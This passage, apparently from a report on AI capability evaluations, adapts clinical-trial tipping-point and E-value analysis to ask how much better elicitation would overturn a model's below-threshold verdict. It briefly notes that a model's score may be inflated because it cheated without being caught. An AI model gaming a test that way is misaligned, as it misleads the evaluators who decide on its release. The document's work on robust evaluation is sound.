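A tipping gap in percentage points is hard to judge without knowing what an attacker would need to gain those points. Computing is the easiest resource to use for this estimate. In AISI's illustration, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 points. At that rate, one doubling would cover the 5.3-point margin, and a budget 3.6 times as large would bring the score itself to 30%.

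If the test in the running example had allowed 10 million tokens per attempt, an attacker who allowed 20 million would be enough to undo the confident verdict. AISI's longer attempts cost about $10 on average, so almost anyone could afford this.

The answer depends heavily on the slope, which AISI chose for its illustration and did not measure on any particular model.

| Assumed gain | Points per doubling | Budget increase that uses up 5.3 points |
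|---|---|---|
| AISI's illustration | 5.4 | 2-fold |
| Average gain on FrontierMath from 1 to 10 million tokens | 3.5 | 3-fold |
| Upper end of what McFadyen and colleagues call a flat curve | 0.3 | Over 200,000-fold |

In practice, the slope also varies. A model may gain 5 points from one doubling of tokens and almost nothing from the next. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, for example, the model's time horizon barely changed. A developer whose verdict depends on the slope should measure it. At AISI's average cost, repeating all 200 runs with a 50-million-token limit would cost about $2,000. This would measure the effect of more tokens, but not of better tools or prompts.

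### Two unknown errors

The score may also be too high, for instance because the model had seen some of the answers or cheated without being caught. The success rate the reference actor could honestly reach is then

20% + elicitation gap − upward error.

The corrected score reaches the 30% threshold when the elicitation gap equals 10 points plus the upward error. On a graph with the upward error on the horizontal axis and the elicitation gap on the vertical axis, this boundary is a straight line that starts at 10 and rises one point for every point of upward error. Above the line, the verdict is a false pass. A parallel line that starts at 5.3 marks where the upper confidence limit reaches 30%, if the standard error again stays the same. Between the lines, the corrected score is below the threshold, but the developer can't be 95% confident that the model is below it.

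Counting runs instead of percentage points turns the line into a staircase like the one for clinical trials. If 8 of the 40 successes were not genuine, better elicitation would have to add 28 successes, instead of 20, for the model to reach the threshold.

Suppose the evaluators believe that the elicitation gap is between 2 and 8 points and the upward error is between 0 and 4. These ranges form a rectangle on the graph, and the worst case is the corner with an 8-point gap and no upward error. The corrected score there is 28%, with an upper limit of 32.7%. The score therefore stays below the threshold throughout the rectangle, but the upper limit exceeds it at that corner. If the two errors tend to grow together, that corner is less likely than it would be if they were independent. The evaluators should also draw the graph only for the tasks the threshold is about.

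Medical researchers already vary several assumptions at once. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses planned for the evoke and evoke+ trials to find which combinations of assumptions about missing results would change the conclusion.

About 15% of the rectangle lies above the lower line, but that would be the chance of the verdict being overturned only if every combination in the rectangle were equally likely. The original staircase display does not show how likely each combination is, which Liublinska and Rubin regard as a basic weakness. Their improved version adds estimates from earlier studies and the predictions of several statistical models. AI evaluators could similarly mark the gaps that other teams have found on comparable tests, but they would have far fewer earlier results to draw on than researchers studying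 an established treatment.

### When a weak test looks robust

A large tipping gap is reassuring only if the test was good. If a tester with a poor setup gets 2% on the running test's tasks and a better tester gets 20% from the same model, the tipping gap is 28 points for the poor test and 10 for the good one. A reader who looked only at these gaps would trust the wrong test. The original prompt for CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow tests, with which GPT-4 Turbo scored 2%, had this problem.

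VanderWeele and Ding give a similar warning about E-values. If two studies have the same E-value, but one adjusted for income, education and occupation and the other only for education, the first is more robust, because its remaining confounders would have to operate separately from all three. A report of a tipping gap likewise needs to describe the elicitation behind the score.

VanderWeele and Ding set no cutoff for a "large" E-value. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes "large" as hard to define in a given context, and compares E-values with benchmarks instead. As one benchmark, VanderWeele and Ding suggest calculating how much bias each known factor would have caused if the researchers had left it out.

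Evaluators can estimate the size of a missed improvement by removing one part of their own setup at a time. When Turtayev and colleagues did this with their hacking agent, each removal lowered its score by 3.5 to 4.7 points. If the test in the running example had missed one improvement of that size, most of its 5.3-point margin would be gone. This estimate still comes only from improvements the testers thought of, and the ones they missed could be larger.

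The choice of scale can also make a verdict look stronger than it is. In the earlier example of a model that scores 1% against a threshold of 5%, the tipping gap is only 4 percentage points, but the odds of success would have to rise more than fivefold. Both descriptions are correct, so a developer that wanted to reassure readers could choose the second. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) leaves the scale to the analyst but suggests odds for success-or-failure results, partly because an adjustment in odds cannot push a success rate below 0% or above 100%.

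Epidemiologists have disagreed since the smoking debate about whether to compare risks as ratios or differences. In *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, Ding and VanderWeele (2014) discuss whether bad temper could explain smokers' higher death rate from coronary heart disease. Smokers had 1.7 times the death rate of nonsmokers, and bad temper was 2.6 times as common among them, so it was a possible explanation on the ratio scale. On the difference scale, the gap was 0.013 percentage points for deaths and 0.012 for bad temper, which seemed to rule it out. Ding and VanderWeele caution that these differences are so close that sampling error could easily reverse their order.

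### Setting the plausible range in advance

Tipping-point analysis still requires someone to decide whether a gap of, say, 5.3 points is plausible. A developer that already knows this figure and wants to release the model may find reasons to think the gap is no larger than 4. VanderWeele and Ding describe a similar criticism of older methods, which let researchers choose assumptions about hidden bias that made a result look robust. Reporting an E-value removes that choice from the calculation, but readers still have to judge the value themselves.

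The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, which concerns therapies for people who have lost some of their ability to use language, states in advance that the result will count as equivocal if plausible assumptions about missing data can overturn it. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure* recommends that neither the experts who judge plausibility nor the people who question them should know the tipping points beforehand, because knowing them could affect both the questions and the answers.

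An AI developer could follow the same steps. Before the test, it would name the reference actor, the tasks and the scale, and ask experts in elicitation how many more points that actor might get from the model. The experts would not see the score. If they put the gap between 0 and 8 points, the running test's verdict would be equivocal, because the 5.3-point gap that would overturn it is within that range. If they put it between 0 and 4, the verdict would stand.

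The experts' answer may depend on the score, since a model that scores 1% and one that scores 50% have different room to improve. The developer could ask for a range at each of several possible scores, or for a range in odds. It should also commit to widening the range if somebody finds a better elicitation method during the test, and to not narrowing it after seeing the result. Because a developer could choose experts who expect small gaps, outsiders should help select the experts and compare their estimates with gaps measured on earlier models.

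A developer can compare the tipping gap with the top of a range, or add the top of that range to the score as a margin, and reach the same verdict either way. But if it publishes only the verdict, it is asking readers to accept its margin. If it also publishes the tipping gap, readers can check whether their own estimate of the elicitation gap, say 3 points or 12, would change the verdict.
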